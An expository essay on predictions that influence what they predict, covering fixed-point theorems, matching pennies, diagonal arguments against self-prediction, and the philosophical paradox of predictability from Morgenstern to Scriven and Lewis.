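# Predictors that are themselves predicted: fixed points, zero-probability conditioning and the limits of self-prediction

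## Predictors whose answers change what they predict

Some predictions alter the events they are about. If a newspaper predicts that a bank will fail, depositors may rush to withdraw their money, and the bank may fail for that reason alone. This creates a difficulty for forecasters who want to give the correct answer, because which answer is correct depends on which one they give. Economists and sociologists have written about such predictions since the 1920s, mostly in connection with markets and elections. Game theorists meet the same difficulty when two people each try to guess what the other will do, and decision theorists meet it when someone tries to predict their own future choice.

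A prediction can change what it predicts only if others learn of it. In *Performative Prediction*, a survey of machine learning research on this problem, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) credit the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani with separating private predictions from public ones in 1954. A private prediction stays with the forecaster and does not affect the outcome, while a public one reaches the people it concerns before they act and may change what they do.

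### Ann and the bridge

Every morning Ann crosses a river, either by the bridge or by the ferry. Before she chooses, a forecaster who knows her habits tells her a probability p that she will take the bridge that day. Let f(p) be the probability that she takes the bridge after hearing p. We call f Ann's *reaction function*. It is defined for every probability the forecaster might announce, including those he never will. We need those unused values to determine whether he could have done better by announcing something else.

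If Ann ignores the forecast, f is constant. If she conforms to it, perhaps because she takes a high number as a sign that the bridge is in good repair, f rises with p. If she acts against it, perhaps because she dislikes being predictable or wants to avoid somebody who hears the same forecast, f falls as p rises. The formulas below are invented, one for each case.

| Ann's reaction | f(p) | Chance of the bridge after a forecast of 0.9 | Forecast that comes out right |
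|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the forecast | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Conforms to it | 0.1 + 0.5p | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| Acts against it | 0.9 − 0.5p | 0.45 | 0.6 |

A forecast of 0.9 is wrong in every row. If Ann ignores forecasts, the forecaster has misjudged her. If she reacts to them, he may have judged her correctly. Suppose she takes the bridge nine mornings in ten when she hears no forecast. Then 0.9 was correct as a private prediction, and it became wrong because announcing it changed how often she takes the bridge.

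A forecast of 0.6 cannot be refuted by what Ann does on a single morning, since she either takes the bridge or doesn't, so "right" needs a definition. A public forecast p is right, or *self-consistent*, if Ann takes the bridge with probability p after hearing p, that is, if f(p) = p. Such a number is called a *fixed point* of f, a value that the function maps to itself. For the Ann who acts against the forecast, the condition is 0.9 − 0.5p = p, which gives p = 0.6.

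Both kinds of reaction are common. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention a video service that predicts a visitor will like a clip and therefore displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. In their opposite example, drivers hear a forecast that a road will be quiet, switch to it and fill it up. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers" and people who do the reverse "hermits". People who join a bank run because they expect others to are trackers, and drivers who crowd onto a road because they expect others to avoid it are hermits. The comparison with Ann is inexact, because trackers and hermits respond to expectations about other people while Ann responds to a forecast about herself, but the curves slope the same way.

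When the curve rises, more than one forecast may be self-consistent. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper that publishes the probability p of a run on a certain bank, to which readers react according to

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so each of those three forecasts would be correct if the newspaper printed it. Any other forecast would be wrong. For example, printing 0.3 would make the probability of a run 0.246, and printing 0.7 would make it 0.718. With the same readers and the same bank, the newspaper could correctly print that a run is unlikely or that it is very likely, so the editor can't choose between the three forecasts on accuracy alone.

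### Existence, finding, reporting

Writers on the subject often confuse three questions: whether a self-consistent p exists, whether the forecaster can find it, and whether he will report it once he has. Such a p may exist even if the forecaster cannot find it, and he may find it but not report it.

A fixed point may not exist. Suppose Ann takes the bridge whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and the ferry otherwise. Every forecast below 0.5 then makes the bridge certain, and every other forecast rules it out, so no p satisfies f(p) = p. This happens because f jumps at 0.5. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and Herbert Simon in a separate paper, proved that a continuous reaction function always has a fixed point.

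A forecaster may know that a fixed point exists without being able to find it. Suppose that Ann's reaction function is f(p) = 1 − p, so that 0.5 is self-consistent, and that the forecaster corrects himself by announcing whatever frequency he last observed. He starts at 0.9 and finds that Ann takes the bridge one time in ten. He then announces 0.1, and she takes it nine times in ten, so his announcements alternate between 0.9 and 0.1 forever. With Ann's milder reaction function in the table, the same method works, moving from 0.9 to 0.45 to 0.675 to 0.5625 and converging to 0.6. He could skip the trial and error if he knew f, but that would require knowing a lot about how people react. Palacio-Vera points out that in economics this includes how far the public will believe the forecast, so a correct public prediction may exist without any forecaster ever learning what it is.

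*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) addresses this gap, which the 1954 proofs left open. It presents an efficient procedure that learns from observed reactions without needing a formula for f, and that works even when f has jumps. The forecaster must choose announcements partly at random, and the guarantee is that forecasts and outcomes agree on average, within an error that shrinks with more observations. Perdomo also notes that forecasts can meet this standard perfectly and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. For example, if Ann's reactions follow f(p) = 1 − p, a forecaster who settles on 0.5 gives the correct probability every morning but no indication of which way she will go.

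A forecaster who knows the self-consistent number may do better by announcing a different one, even if he is paid only for accuracy. Accuracy is usually rewarded with a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the forecaster the highest expected reward for stating his true belief, provided that the statement does not affect the event. Oesterheld and colleagues drop this condition. They prove that for every strictly proper rule (one under which any other report earns strictly less), some reaction function has a single fixed point that is not the best-paying report. The last row of the table shows why. By announcing a little less than 0.6, the forecaster makes Ann a little more likely to take the bridge, and a more lopsided chance is easier to score well on. This gain can outweigh the penalty for a small error.

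### Holmes, Moriarty and the Last National Bank

The economist Oskar Morgenstern raised the problem in his 1928 thesis on economic forecasting. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell his argument, any forecast published with authority would set off economic activity that changed the outcome and made the forecast invalid. Morgenstern also saw the problem in a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes boards a train from London to Dover, where he can escape to the Continent, and sees his enemy Professor Moriarty on the platform as the train pulls out. Moriarty can hire a special train and catch up. Each man must choose between Dover and Canterbury, the only stop on the way, without knowing the other's choice, and if they choose the same station, Holmes dies. The sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite kind of case in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). His example is the Last National Bank, which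 is solvent in 1932 until a rumour of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money, which ruins the bank. He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false account of a situation that provokes behaviour which makes it true. In a footnote he named its counterpart, the "suicidal prophecy", which fails because people react to it.

Morgenstern's conclusion was too strong. Even if announcing a forecast changes the outcome, some forecast may still be correct once announced, and the table includes two versions of Ann who react to the forecast and for whom a correct public forecast exists. His Holmes and Moriarty example is harder to dismiss, because each man is trying to predict the other and wants the other's prediction to be wrong.

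### When both sides predict

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, a traveller must cross a river by one of three bridges. One is safe, one carries a 10% risk of falling rocks, and one a 20% risk of a cobra bite. The choice is easy because neither rocks nor snakes adjust to the traveller's plans. The problem changes if the traveller is a fugitive and an armed pursuer waits at whichever bridge she thinks he will pick. She will expect him to take the safe bridge, so he should risk the rocks, but she can follow that reasoning too, and any reason he has to pick a particular bridge is also a reason for her to wait there.

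Game theorists study the simplest form of this circle in a game called matching pennies. Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails and then show it. If the coins match, Even wins a penny from Odd. If they differ, Odd wins a penny from Even. The table lists Even's winnings first.

| | Odd shows heads | Odd shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Even shows heads | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
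| Even shows tails | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

A *best response* is an action with the highest expected payoff, given what a player believes about the others. If each player expects the other to show heads, Even's best response is heads and Odd's is tails. In each of the four cells, one player would rather have shown the other face, so if both players knew any pair of definite choices in advance, one of them would want to switch.

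Each player can avoid being exploited by using a *mixed strategy*, a choice made at random with stated probabilities. Suppose Odd shows heads with probability q. Even then expects q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 from showing heads, and (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q from showing tails. Even should therefore always show heads if q is above 1/2 and always show tails if q is below 1/2, and in both cases Odd will lose more often than not. The two amounts are equal only at q = 1/2, where both are zero and Even has nothing to exploit. The same calculation for Odd shows that Even's probability of heads must also be 1/2. Each player's strategy is then a best response to the other's, and such a pair of strategies is called a *Nash equilibrium*, after the mathematician John Nash.

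In terms of forecasts, the same condition is that each player responds optimally to a prediction of the other, and both predictions are correct. A Nash equilibrium is therefore related to a self-consistent forecast. Odd could announce the 50/50 strategy in advance and lose nothing, as long as Even cannot foresee how the particular toss will land. However, the equilibrium gives neither player a positive reason to toss a fair coin, since heads, tails and every mixture have an expected payoff of zero against one. Each player's odds must be equal because the other player would gain from any departure. If Even's prize for matching on heads rises from 1 to 7 and the other payoffs stay the same, Even's equilibrium strategy remains 50/50, but Odd now shows heads only one time in five. This is because Even's two options have the same expected payoff when Odd's probability of heads, q, satisfies 7q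 − (1 − q) = 1 − 2q, which gives q = 0.2.

Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann treated Holmes's train in this way in their 1944 book, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Carter (1988), in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, reproduces their payoffs to Moriarty: 100 if the two men meet at either station, 0 if Holmes gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty rides on to Dover, and −50 if Holmes reaches Dover alone and escapes. In equilibrium, Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 0.6 and Holmes with probability 0.4. They meet with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. Holmes reaches the Continent with probability 0.16, and with probability 0.36 he escapes at Canterbury but Moriarty remains at large.

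Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote in a footnote that Holmes was "as good as 48% dead" when the train left London. Carter objects that this confuses the odds before the journey with its result, since Holmes is either dead or alive once both men have chosen. The objection matters for predicting any player who uses a mixed strategy, because even a perfect forecast of the strategy gives only probabilities and leaves open what the player will do this time.

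### Predicting oneself

To choose between the bridge and the ferry, Ann needs some idea of what will happen if she takes each. The standard tool is *conditional probability*, the probability of one thing given another, and the standard way to compute it is what Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, calls the ratio formula:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), where P(B) > 0.

Suppose Ann takes the bridge with probability 0.6, and both takes the bridge and arrives late with probability 0.15. Then the probability that she is late, given that she takes the bridge, is 0.15/0.6 = 0.25. If P(B) is zero, the formula divides by zero and gives no number.

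That restriction seems harmless when B is someone else's action or the weather, but Holmes has to include his own actions in his calculations. Moriarty will go wherever he expects Holmes to be, so to predict Moriarty, Holmes must predict Moriarty's forecast of him. To judge whether that forecast is accurate, Holmes must know where he himself will get off. He therefore needs to predict a choice that he is still making and that will depend on what he predicts.

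## Why an agent can falsify any definite prediction it is told

Suppose the forecaster may no longer give Ann a probability. Each morning he must tell her either "bridge" or "ferry", and she has decided to take whichever one he doesn't name. He will be wrong every morning, however well he knows her.

Let P be 1 if the forecaster announces that Ann will take the bridge and 0 if he announces the ferry. Let A be 1 if she then takes the bridge and 0 if she takes the ferry.

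1. Ann learns P before she acts.
2. She does the opposite, so A = 1 − P.
3. The forecast is correct only if P = A.
4. A correct forecast therefore needs P = 1 − P. The only solution is P = 1/2, which is not one of the two permitted answers.

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, give roughly this argument and point out that better information would not help the forecaster. Suppose he says "ferry" whenever he can find no correct answer. He can then work out that he will say "ferry" and that Ann will take the bridge, but he can't tell her this, because if he said "bridge" she would take the ferry.

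Ann does not need free will, or even a mind, to falsify a prediction she is told. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a simple machine with two lights that flashes red when someone feeds it the prediction "green", and green when they feed it "red".

### A program that contains its own predictor

A program can falsify a prediction about itself without being told it, by computing the prediction itself. Suppose a program called Predict takes the source code of any program that outputs 0 or 1 and works out which it will output. A second program, Contrary, obtains its own source code, runs Predict on it and outputs the opposite of the result, so any answer Predict gives about Contrary is wrong. Predict can avoid a wrong answer only by running forever, and in that case Contrary never outputs anything either.

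Contrary can obtain its own source code without storing a full copy of itself, which would have to contain a copy of the copy, and so on. Programmers do this with a trick called quining, which splits the program into two halves. The first half stores an exact copy of the second half as text. The second half uses that text twice, once inside quotation marks to reconstruct the first half, and once without them as a copy of itself. Joining these two pieces gives the complete source code. The mathematician Stephen Kleene proved a general theorem to this effect, and *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) notes that it also allows two programs to have access to each other's code.

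Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, after a method that Georg Cantor published in 1891. The argument uses a table with a row for every program and a column for every source code that a program might receive as input. Reversing every entry on the diagonal, where each program receives its own code, gives a list that differs from every row in at least one place, so no program in the table produces it. But if Predict never failed, a program could produce it. Alan Turing used the same method to show that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Dorst explains in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* that the proof constructs a machine that stops if the supposed tester predicts it will run forever, and runs forever if the tester predicts it will stop.

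Two programs that try to predict each other by simulation face a different problem. Suppose Even and Odd, the players of matching pennies, are programs with access to each other's code. To find out what Odd will show, Even runs a copy of Odd. That copy runs a copy of Even, which runs another copy of Odd, and no copy ever reaches the line where it chooses heads or tails. Faster computers would not help, because there is no innermost copy to finish first. Even could stop ten levels down and guess, but then every prediction above that level would depend on the guess. Fallenstein and her co-authors quote the game theorist Ken Binmore, who observed that a universal machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while taking part in the game.

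### A sequence that defeats each predictor

The computer scientist Shane Legg gives a version of the argument that doesn't require anyone to hear a forecast or have a motive for defying it. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) considers programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and forecast the next symbol at each step. For any such program p that always gives an answer, there is a sequence that p forecasts wrongly at every step. Its first symbol is the opposite of what p forecasts before seeing anything, its second is the opposite of what p forecasts after seeing the first, and so on. A computer can generate this sequence by running p and reversing each forecast.

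For example, suppose p first forecasts 0 and then always forecasts the previous symbol. The sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, … defeats it at every step, but another predictor will get every symbol right. Legg proves that every computable sequence has a predictor that learns it, so no sequence here is unpredictable in itself. Randomising the forecasts doesn't help, because the sequence can always continue with the symbol the predictor is less likely to forecast, and the predictor will then do no better than a coin toss.

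Legg extends this diagonal argument by measuring how complex a predictor must be. He defines the complexity of a sequence as the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Adding a few lines to a predictor p gives a program that generates a sequence p fails to predict, so every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least about n itself, even with unlimited time and data. Legg also shows that little more than n is enough.

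A predictor can avoid being falsified in this way only if no computer can run it. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) suggests calling a predictor universal if it converges to correct predictions on all computable patterns. Ray Solomonoff's method from the 1960s does this, but no program can carry it out exactly, so no program can use it to do the opposite of what it forecasts.

### Popper, MacKay and Scriven

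Philosophers came to the problem through determinism. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that could foresee the whole future because it knew the laws of nature and the state of every particle. Karl Popper asked in 1950 whether a predictor that was itself part of the physical world could do this, since it would have to predict itself. Rummens and Cuypers summarise his three arguments. Two are, in essence, that a physical predictor cannot describe its own activity of describing, and that it cannot hold enough information about itself. The other uses Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of proof to argue that a computer cannot predict whether it will later be able to answer a certain question about the consistency of its own information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could make the computer return an error message to every mathematical question, and that anyone could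 predict the error message.

According to Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Popper took the impossibility of self-prediction to suggest that the universe as a whole is indeterministic. But a predictor's lack of information about itself does not imply indeterminism. A clock's hands move regularly even though the clock contains no description of its own workings.

The brain researcher Donald MacKay focused on what the person being predicted can believe, rather than what a predictor can calculate. MacKay (1960), in *Man as a Mechanism*, a talk restating an argument he published in the journal *Mind* the same year, imagines a scientist who can read a man's brain and write down what it will do next. If the note is about the man's breathing, reading it may excite him and change the rate, but the scientist can allow for that change when writing the note. MacKay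 thought that no such allowance was possible if the note described the part of the brain that takes in the note, because that part would already have to be in the state that reading was supposed to produce. The man would be wrong to believe the note, although the scientist could believe it as long as he kept it to himself. MacKay concluded that the description is "logically indeterminate" for the man, and that it is not "the truth", because anyone would be right to believe the truth.

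MacKay's standard for truth is too strict. Rummens and Cuypers object that under it, no statement about a person's future actions is true or false, even if the person never hears it. The argument also shows less than MacKay wanted. Reading "you will take the bridge" changes Ann's brain, but she may still take the bridge. Whether a note about her choice is still correct after she reads it depends on how she reacts, just as it does with a note about her breathing.

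Michael Scriven's *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) gives a proof in which nobody tells the agent the prediction. It assumes that the agent chooses rationally, has all the predictor's information, and can finish any calculation from it before choosing. The agent must also be "contrapredictive", meaning that surprising the predictor is worth more to them than the difference between their best and worst options. If the bridge is worth 5 to Ann and the ferry 3, surprising the forecaster must be worth more than 2. Suppose the forecaster's information implied a true prediction of what she will do. Ann would derive the same prediction and do something else, making the prediction false. The information therefore implies either a false prediction or none.

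Scriven thought this worse for forecasters than the familiar problem with announcing predictions, which they can avoid by keeping quiet. "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not," he wrote. He also answered the objection that a person could not defy a predictor who knew everything about them. Suppose someone guesses aloud whether Scriven will turn his head left or right, and he turns it the other way. An all-knowing predictor might have announced the opposite, but after ten rounds the chance that the guesser never matched what that predictor would have announced is 1 in 1,024. So Scriven has almost certainly defied an announcement that full knowledge would have produced. He cannot defy two forecasters at once if one says "left" and the other says "right", because one of them will be correct.

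### Who finishes first

David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson found a gap in Scriven's proof. Their paper, *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), points out that the proof needs both the forecaster and Ann to finish their calculations. If the forecaster runs out of time, his failure shows only that he needed more time. If Ann runs out of time, she never learns his prediction and cannot defy it. Scriven assumed that both could have enough time, and Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to accept that assumption.

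Suppose, for example, that the forecaster and Ann must each follow the other's reasoning to its end and then need an hour to draw a conclusion. If he has ten hours, she needs eleven, and if she has eleven, he needs twelve, so no pair of time limits gives both of them enough time. Lewis and Richardson compare this to an arms race in which each country needs more weapons than the other. Giving Ann unlimited time doesn't help, because the forecaster could have unlimited time too, and then neither would ever stop, like the two programs that simulate each other.

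They grant Scriven that for any given predictor there is some agent it cannot predict. Scriven wanted the stronger conclusion that a single agent could defeat every possible predictor, but his proof does not show this. Legg's result is also of the weaker kind, since every predictor fails on some sequence but no computable sequence defeats all predictors.

However, the objection does not apply when the forecaster tells Ann his prediction, because she can then do the opposite without repeating his calculation. The box with two lights falsifies the answer of any predictor that must feed it one, however fast the predictor is. Rummens and Cuypers ensure that the agent can do the same by fixing a time for the announcement that leaves the agent a definite interval to react.

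### Whether this conflicts with determinism

The box is a deterministic machine, so it would be odd if it refuted determinism. Yet if the present state of the universe and the laws of nature together determine everything that will happen, someone who knew both could seemingly always predict correctly. Philosophers call this the *paradox of predictability*.

Rummens and Cuypers resolve it by distinguishing a predictor inside the universe from one outside. Determinism settles what the forecaster will say and what Ann will do, but nothing guarantees that the two will match, as a correct forecast requires. An observer outside the universe can correctly predict that the forecaster will say "ferry" and that Ann will take the bridge, because this prediction is not an event that Ann could respond to.

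Ismael questions whether anybody inside the universe could have Laplace's information. In relativity theory nothing travels faster than light, so influences that will reach Ann tomorrow may come from places that nobody here can have heard from today. Even in Newton's physics, a list of facts settles the future only if it is complete, and nobody collecting facts can be sure of having them all. These are good reasons to doubt that Laplace's intelligence could exist among us, but the forecaster's failure doesn't depend on them. He may understand the box perfectly and still have no correct answer to give it. Ismael's second explanation, that every way of calculating the result depends on the forecaster's own prediction, fits this case better.

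Dorst thinks "paradox" is the wrong word, since the only impossibility is that a perfect predictor forecasts what the device will do, the device receives the forecast, and the device works properly, all at once. He explains this impossibility by arguing that laws of nature are summaries of everything that ever happens, including the future, so a predictor with such a device ahead of it cannot yet know them. But the explanation doesn't need a theory of laws, because the wiring of the two-light box already explains why no forecast given to it can be correct.

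Victor Gijsbers, whose argument Takács reports, traces the paradox to Turing's proof. He argues that it arises whether or not the agent hears the prediction or the predictor is inside the universe. If the universe can run the predictor's procedure, something in it can run that procedure and do the opposite of what it predicts, so even a disembodied spirit using the same procedure would fail. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, accepts the example as technically correct but denies that it explains every case, because a forecaster may have the correct answer stored in memory but be unable to reveal it.

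Both are right about their own examples. Predict has no correct answer about Contrary, even in private, while Ann's forecaster has a correct answer but cannot say it. Determinism does not fail in either example, since Contrary is as deterministic as any other program. Takács concludes that "scientific determinism" contradicts itself, but defines it to include predictability from within the universe. Syrakos (2023), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, rejects even the milder conclusion that a deterministic universe must be fundamentally unpredictable.

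### Dropping the premises one at a time

The argument rules out a forecaster who always gives a definite answer, lets the agent learn it in time to react, and is right about every agent. A forecaster who meets only two of these three conditions may be possible.

Suppose first that he keeps the forecast secret. He can write "bridge" on a slip of paper, seal it until the evening and be right every day, as long as Ann cannot work out what he wrote. She might work it out by repeating his calculation, or he might reveal it by acting on it. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurer turns down a driver with a terrible record. The driver realises that the insurer expects another accident, takes more care and proves the insurer wrong.

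An agent who is too slow to react to a forecast is also predictable. If the forecaster tells Ann she will take the ferry when she is already boarding, he will be right. Rummens and Cuypers reply that he has merely waited until she could no longer react, which hardly counts as predicting. In practice, whether it counts is a matter of degree, since a forecast that comes too late for Ann to falsify may still be early enough to be useful to the ferryman.

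Next, Ann may not want to defy him. With two options and two possible announcements, she can follow only four rules.

| Ann's rule | After hearing "bridge" | After hearing "ferry" | Correct announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the bridge | bridge | bridge | "bridge" |
| Always takes the ferry | ferry | ferry | "ferry" |
| Does what she hears | bridge | ferry | either |
| Does the opposite | ferry | bridge | none |

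Only the last rule defeats the forecaster, and Ann won't follow it if she is only mildly contrary. If the bridge is worth 5 to her, the ferry 3 and a surprise only 1, she takes the bridge whatever he says. Most of the possible rules allow a correct announcement, although Rummens and Cuypers write that there will generally be no correct prediction when an action depends on the prediction of it. With n options, the share of rules that allow no correct announcement is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is a quarter for two options and never rises above about 37%. People don't pick their rules at random, though, and a long list of forecasts is harder to get right. Alvin Goldman imagined a "book of life" that a man could read without making it false. If the reader responded to each of a hundred separate forecasts in it by one of the four rules, chosen at random, the chance that all of them had a correct version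 would be (3/4)¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10 trillion.

Finally, the forecaster may be allowed to answer with a probability. The fourth step of the argument then has the solution P = 1/2. Scriven denied that this would help, because an agent told that they will do something r% of the time can do it (100 − r)% of the time instead. But when r = 50, the two percentages are equal and the forecast comes true. Fallenstein and colleagues use this solution for a program like Contrary, letting the device it consults give each of its two answers at random with probability 1/2. To defeat every probability the forecaster might announce, Ann needs a reaction function with no fixed point, which must be discontinuous.

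## Public predictions that come true: fixed points

Morgenstern's case against public forecasting rested on an infinite regress. A forecaster announces a price, people react, and the price comes out different. If he announces a new price that allows for their reaction, people react to that one too, and so on. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) replaced these successive corrections with an equation.

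They modelled the market for an ordinary commodity, whose price depends on the price that suppliers expect. Suppose that farmers who expect a high price for grain sow more of it, which lowers the price, and that announcing a price P leads to an actual price of 12 − 0.5P. If a forecaster announces 10, the price will be 7. If he then announces 7, it will be 8.5. But he can solve P = 12 − 0.5P to get P = 8, and if he announces 8 from the start, the price will be 8.

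The philosopher Roger Buck took the result to mean that public prediction works when the corrections converge, so that the forecaster catches up with the public after a series of wrong forecasts. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, called this a "tempting mistake". A forecaster who knows how the public will react to a forecast does not need to make wrong ones first, and the equation may have a solution even if the corrections would never reach it.

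The answer of 8 assumes that the farmers believe the forecaster completely. If they move only halfway from an earlier expectation of 10 towards his forecast, the correct forecast is 7.6. Palacio-Vera quotes Grunberg and Modigliani's conclusion that the major difficulties of social prediction "turn out to be those of private predictions". That conclusion is fair only if private prediction includes learning how people react to forecasts.

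Simon's paper of the same year was about elections. Some voters are drawn to the side that a forecast puts ahead (a bandwagon effect), and others to the side it puts behind (an underdog effect). Suppose that a candidate would win 52% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and that an underdog effect changes her share to 0.62 − 0.2P once a newspaper predicts P. If the newspaper predicted 52%, she would get 51.6%, but if it predicted 51.67%, she would get 51.67% and the forecast would be correct.

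### Brouwer's theorem

These equations are easy to solve because the reactions are straight lines. To show that a solution exists for reactions of any shape, all three economists relied on a theorem that L. E. J. Brouwer published in 1911. *An essay on the history of DSGE models* (2024) gives it in roughly this form:

If S is a nonempty, compact and convex set in a finite-dimensional space, then every continuous function f from S to itself has at least one point x with f(x) = x.

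A set is compact if it is bounded and includes its boundary. It is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A function is continuous if it has no jumps. The probabilities from 0 to 1 form a compact, convex set, so the theorem covers any continuous reaction function Ann might have.

The proof is short in this one-dimensional case. Let g(p) = f(p) − p, the resulting probability minus the announced one.

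1. At p = 0, g(0) = f(0), which cannot be negative.
2. At p = 1, g(1) = f(1) − 1, which cannot be positive.
3. Since f has no jumps, g has none either. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function that starts at or above zero and ends at or below it must equal zero somewhere in between.
4. Where g(p) = 0, f(p) = p.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present Simon's version of the argument as a drawing. Any continuous line drawn inside a square from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. Each point on that diagonal represents a forecast that equals its own result.

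Suppose Ann's reaction function is f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p, and let g(p) = f(p) − p. Then g(0) = 0.9 and g(1) = −0.7, so a fixed point lies between 0 and 1. Solving 0.9 − 0.6p = p gives p = 0.9/1.6 = 0.5625. After hearing that number, Ann takes the bridge with probability 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.5625 = 0.5625.

The general theorem matters when one announcement contains several numbers. Suppose the forecaster also predicts Ben, and that both Ann and Ben hear both forecasts, a for Ann and b for Ben. Ann avoids Ben and takes the bridge with probability 0.9 − 0.6b, while Ben follows Ann and takes it with probability 0.2 + 0.5a. Each person's probability depends on the forecast for the other, so the forecaster has to solve for both together, and a little algebra gives a = 0.6 and b = 0.5. If the reactions are nonlinear, there may be no formula for the solution. *Economic Networks* (2022) calls the proof that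 one still exists "challenging" in more than one dimension. It also cautions that the theorem requires only weak conditions but guarantees neither uniqueness nor stability.

### When the reaction jumps

The proof fails for the Ann who takes the bridge exactly when p is below 0.5, because her g drops from 0.5 to −0.5 at p = 0.5 without passing through zero.

She can defeat every forecast in this way only if she is perfectly precise. Suppose she has trouble telling 0.49 from 0.51, and her probability of taking the bridge falls steadily from 1 to 0 between those two forecasts. The curve is steep but has no jump. A forecast of 0.5 is now self-consistent, because after hearing it she takes the bridge half the time. The theorem guarantees a correct forecast inside the band of uncertainty, however narrow the band is.

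Shizuo Kakutani's theorem of 1941 extends this result to functions that jump, provided that the agent is indifferent at the jump. It replaces the function f with a rule φ that assigns to each point x a set φ(x) of permitted responses. S must again be nonempty, compact and convex. Each φ(x) must be nonempty and convex, and the graph of φ must be closed, meaning that it includes the limits of its own points. Then some point s satisfies s ∈ φ(s), so s is one of its own permitted responses, though not necessarily the only one. *A few good choices* (2025) uses this form of the theorem to prove that an economic equilibrium exists.

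Suppose Ann wants to avoid an acquaintance who will take the bridge with the announced probability p. She avoids him with probability 1 − p if she takes the bridge and with probability p if she takes the ferry. Her best responses are then:

| Forecast | Ann's best responses | φ(p), the permitted probabilities of the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| p below 0.5 | bridge | only 1 |
| p = 0.5 | bridge, ferry or any mixture | everything from 0 to 1 |
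| p above 0.5 | ferry | only 0 |

The forecast 0.5 belongs to φ(0.5), so it is a fixed point in Kakutani's sense. This depends on the mixtures. If Ann were willing to take either route at 0.5 but unwilling to randomise, φ(0.5) would contain only 0 and 1, so it would not be convex and would not include 0.5.

For the forecast to come true, Ann must therefore do something she has no reason to do. At 0.5 all her options are equally good, but the forecaster is right only if she mixes exactly 50/50. If she disliked the bridge a little, so that she became indifferent at p = 0.3, she would have to take it with probability exactly 0.3. Her preferences allow these odds, but only the forecast determines them. An agent who enjoyed embarrassing forecasters could choose any other odds and be no worse off. If Ann always takes the ferry when the forecast is exactly 0.5, she has a definite response there,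 so Kakutani's theorem does not apply to her, and no public forecast about her is correct.

A crowd can meet the continuity condition even if no one in it chooses at random. Suppose a thousand commuters each take the bridge if the forecast share of bridge users is below a personal limit, and otherwise take the ferry. Their limits are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6. Each commuter switches abruptly, but the share who take the bridge falls smoothly as the forecast rises. If the forecaster announces 0.5, the half with higher limits take the bridge, so the forecast comes true. The 1954 papers were about crowds of this kind, and continuity is a much easier assumption to justify for a market or an electorate than for one person.

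### Votes, choices and continuity

Critics doubted that Simon could use continuous variables even for electorates. The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected in 1982 that votes come in whole numbers, so a theorem about continuous quantities could not apply to them. The cosmologist John Barrow repeated the objection in a letter, *In short* (1998), writing that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". Simon replied to his critics in 1982 and returned to the subject in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997).

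For votes, the objection can be answered with simple arithmetic. Suppose a forecaster announces how many votes a candidate will receive in a town of 10,000 voters, and raising the announcement by one vote changes the result by at most three. The result cannot be below a forecast of zero or above a forecast of 10,000. Each time the forecast rises by one vote, the gap between them (result minus forecast) changes by at most four votes, up to three from the result and one from the forecast. Where the gap changes from positive to zero or negative, the errors before and after the change add up to at most four votes, so one of them is at most two. Some announcement is therefore correct to within two votes, even though nothing in the example is continuous.

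Barrow is right about one person's choice if the forecaster must say which option the person will choose, as in the argument that Ann can falsify any definite prediction. He wanted to explain how Simon's theorem could be compatible with the arguments of Popper and MacKay that such predictions are impossible. For MacKay's argument at least, distinguishing definite forecasts from probability forecasts removes much of the conflict. Ann's choice has only two values, but the theorem requires the forecast to vary continuously, and a forecast of the probability that she chooses one option can take any value from 0 to 1.

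The 1954 result assumes that people react continuously to forecasts, which they may not do. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that the result has survived several attacks on its logic, but that some authors, for whom it cites Henshel's 1995 work, think continuous reactions conflict with what we know of society and that the result therefore rarely applies. Elections with a minimum vote share for entering parliament show how reactions could be discontinuous. Suppose that a small party needs 5%, and that supporters of a larger ally vote for it if a forecast puts it below that. It then gets 7% after any forecast below 5% and 4% after any other, so no published forecast can be right.

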